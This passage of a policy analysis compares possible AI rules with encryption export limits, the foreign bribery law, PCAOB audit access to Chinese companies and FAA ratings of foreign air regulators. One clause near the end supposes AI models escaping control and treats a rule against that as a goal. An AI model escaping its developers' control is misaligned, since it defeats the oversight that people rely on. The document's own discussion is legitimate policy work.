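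The export limits may still have delayed the spread of strong encryption. Many people use whatever security comes with their software, so weak exported versions probably kept some foreign messages readable for years. An AI rule that some people evade can likewise be worth having if the aim is to give defenders a few months to repair their systems, but the PGP case suggests that such a rule would not keep a capability away from determined people permanently.

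The encryption limits applied only to American companies' sales abroad, so a foreign rival could pick up every sale they lost. The case is therefore a better warning about rules that delay American sales in Brazil or India than about a test that every model sold in the United States must pass.

### Audits of Chinese companies

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must have their accounts audited, and a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects the auditors. For more than a decade, China refused to let the PCAOB fully inspect audit firms there. Chinese authorities cited state secrets law, among other grounds, according to DLA Piper (2022). The United States was trying to get China to grant access that other countries already gave.

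The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020 required American exchanges to stop trading in the affected companies if Chinese authorities obstructed inspections for three years in a row. Prentice, Xie and Heavey (2022) reported for Reuters that about 200 Chinese companies were at risk, including Alibaba. The competitiveness worry this time was that the companies would move to Hong Kong and take the trading business with them.

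In August 2022 US and Chinese regulators signed an agreement on audit inspections, and the PCAOB's chair promised to have staff "on the ground by mid-September", according to the Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB gains ‘complete access’ to audit firms in China*. On December 15 the board declared it had complete access for the first time. Orrick's *PCAOB Secures Complete Inspection Access to Audits of Chinese Companies* (2022) explains that this reset the three-year countdown to delisting. Two weeks later Congress shortened the countdown to two years.

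PCAOB (2022) credits the Act for this access. A regulator would naturally praise a law that strengthened it, but the timing supports the claim, since years of talks had achieved much less. The access was also useful. The board's first two inspection reports, published in May 2023, showed serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits its staff had examined.

The success was partial. In August 2022 five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. China could thus allow inspections for companies that needed American investors while shielding some of its most sensitive ones. The board must also reassess China's cooperation every year, which is why Accounting Today's *PCAOB gives China a passing grade on inspection access* included "for now" in its headline.

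### Ratings for foreign aviation regulators

In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then began to assess whether foreign governments were supervising their airlines properly. It rates each country's regulator rather than each airline, so it doesn't have to inspect every foreign plane and crew.

The program works because a foreign airline needs an American permit to fly to the United States. Before the Transportation Department grants one, it asks the FAA to evaluate the regulator in the airline's home country. A country that meets the standard gets a Category 1 rating. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, as the Flight Safety Foundation reported when Costa Rica lost its top rating in 2019. American airlines also have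 to stop selling seats under their own names on flights those airlines operate.

These restrictions give governments a reason to improve. The FAA downgraded Mexico in 2021 after finding several failures to meet minimum standards, and Mexico took more than two years to recover its rating. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) lists Mexico and Costa Rica in Category 1 and Bangladesh in Category 2 as of April 2025. The ratings measure how well governments supervise airlines, not how many crashes the program has prevented.

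The restrictions fall on foreign rivals, so American airlines had little reason to complain about competition, though airlines with foreign partners lose some business. Other governments imitated the program. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, began compulsory audits of its members in 1999, and the European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006.

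According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the FAA checks countries against ICAO's standards rather than its own, so Mexico had already accepted the rules it broke. No such standards exist for frontier AI. An American agency that rated China's supervision of its AI laboratories would first have to persuade China, or at least other countries, that the test was fair.

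The FAA also loses its influence when there is no traffic left to restrict. In 2022 it downgraded Russia's air safety rating, which barred Russian airlines from expanding their service, according to AVweb's *FAA Downgrades Russia Air Safety Rating*. But the United States had already closed its airspace to them over the war in Ukraine, so the downgrade had almost no effect on them. If Congress banned Chinese AI models outright, their developers would likewise have no American sales to lose and less reason to accept American tests.

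### What the successful rules had in common

The rules worked best when the United States controlled something that foreigners wanted, officials could see violations and buyers had few ways around the rule. The two kinds of foreign AI product differ sharply on all three:

| | What the United States can withhold | How visible a violation is | What people can use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign bribery ban | A listing or business in the United States | Hidden, but it may leave traces in company accounts | Before the treaty, foreign companies that were free to bribe |
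| Encryption export limits | Only American products | Sales are visible, private copying is not | Foreign products and free software |
| Audit inspections | A listing on an American exchange | Obvious, because inspectors know when someone blocks them | Exchanges in Hong Kong and mainland China |
| Aviation ratings | New flights to the United States | Obvious, because planes have to land | Other airlines under the same rule |
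| Hosted AI services | American customers | Sales are visible, training abroad is not | Other services under the same test |
| Open-weight models | Commercial hosting and use by large companies | The release is visible, private use is not | Copies that people already have |

A hosted AI service looks most like an airline, because it depends on American customers, and officials can test what it sells. If a service fails the test, its customers can switch to one that has passed. Alternatives weaken a rule only when the rule doesn't cover them, as was the case with the foreign encryption products.

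Downloaded model weights look much more like PGP, because a copy keeps working after the law changes. But PGP ran on ordinary home computers, so the government never had the kind of control over PGP that it has over the largest models through cloud companies.

The bribery law also offers a model for dealing with violations that officials cannot see. Prosecutors often struggle to prove that a payment was a bribe, but under the Act's accounting rules they can bring a civil case over false records without proving intent. Christensen and colleagues find that since 2005 those rules have supported more successful cases against listed companies than the ban on bribery itself. Congress could likewise require AI developers to keep accurate records of their safety tests and of how they use models internally. An agency could then prove that a company's logs were false, even if it might never prove that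 the company broke a limit on AI research. This would work much better in the United States than in China, where American investigators can't collect the logs.

### Where the comparisons break down

An AI law would have to work faster than these earlier laws did. The bribery ban took 20 years to produce a treaty, and the audit law took two years to get inspectors into Chinese firms. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete kept doubling at the rate METR measured, it would grow about 100-fold in the two years before an AI law as fast as the audit law began to work. An AI law would need deadlines set in months, and Congress would have to make them hard to postpone, since Trump repeatedly delayed the TikTok ban.

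Foreign bribery also does a different kind of harm from AI. A bribe from a German company might make an American company lose a contract, but it did not endanger Americans. Congress passed the 1977 law partly because American bribes were embarrassing friendly governments during the Cold War. Brewster recounts how Lockheed's payments of more than $12 million helped to bring down a Japanese prime minister. The law could serve that purpose even if companies from other countries kept paying bribes, much as a rule that keeps American models from escaping would be useful even if other countries did not adopt it. A rule against help with biological weapons depends far more on other countries adopting it too.

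Prosecutors can also punish a bribe years later and still deter the next one. Siemens paid its fine long after it had paid many of the bribes. A fine after an AI catastrophe would come too late to prevent the damage, so the AI proposals rely on tests before release. Those tests also delay products that would have done no harm.

China's concession on audits is the most relevant precedent for getting evaluators into its AI companies, but evaluators would be asking for much more, since audit papers show whether a company's revenue is real and not how it trains its models. Alibaba has a New York listing to protect, so it might accept some testing to keep its American business. A laboratory that works closely with the state could instead leave the American market, as PetroChina did when it delisted from New York.
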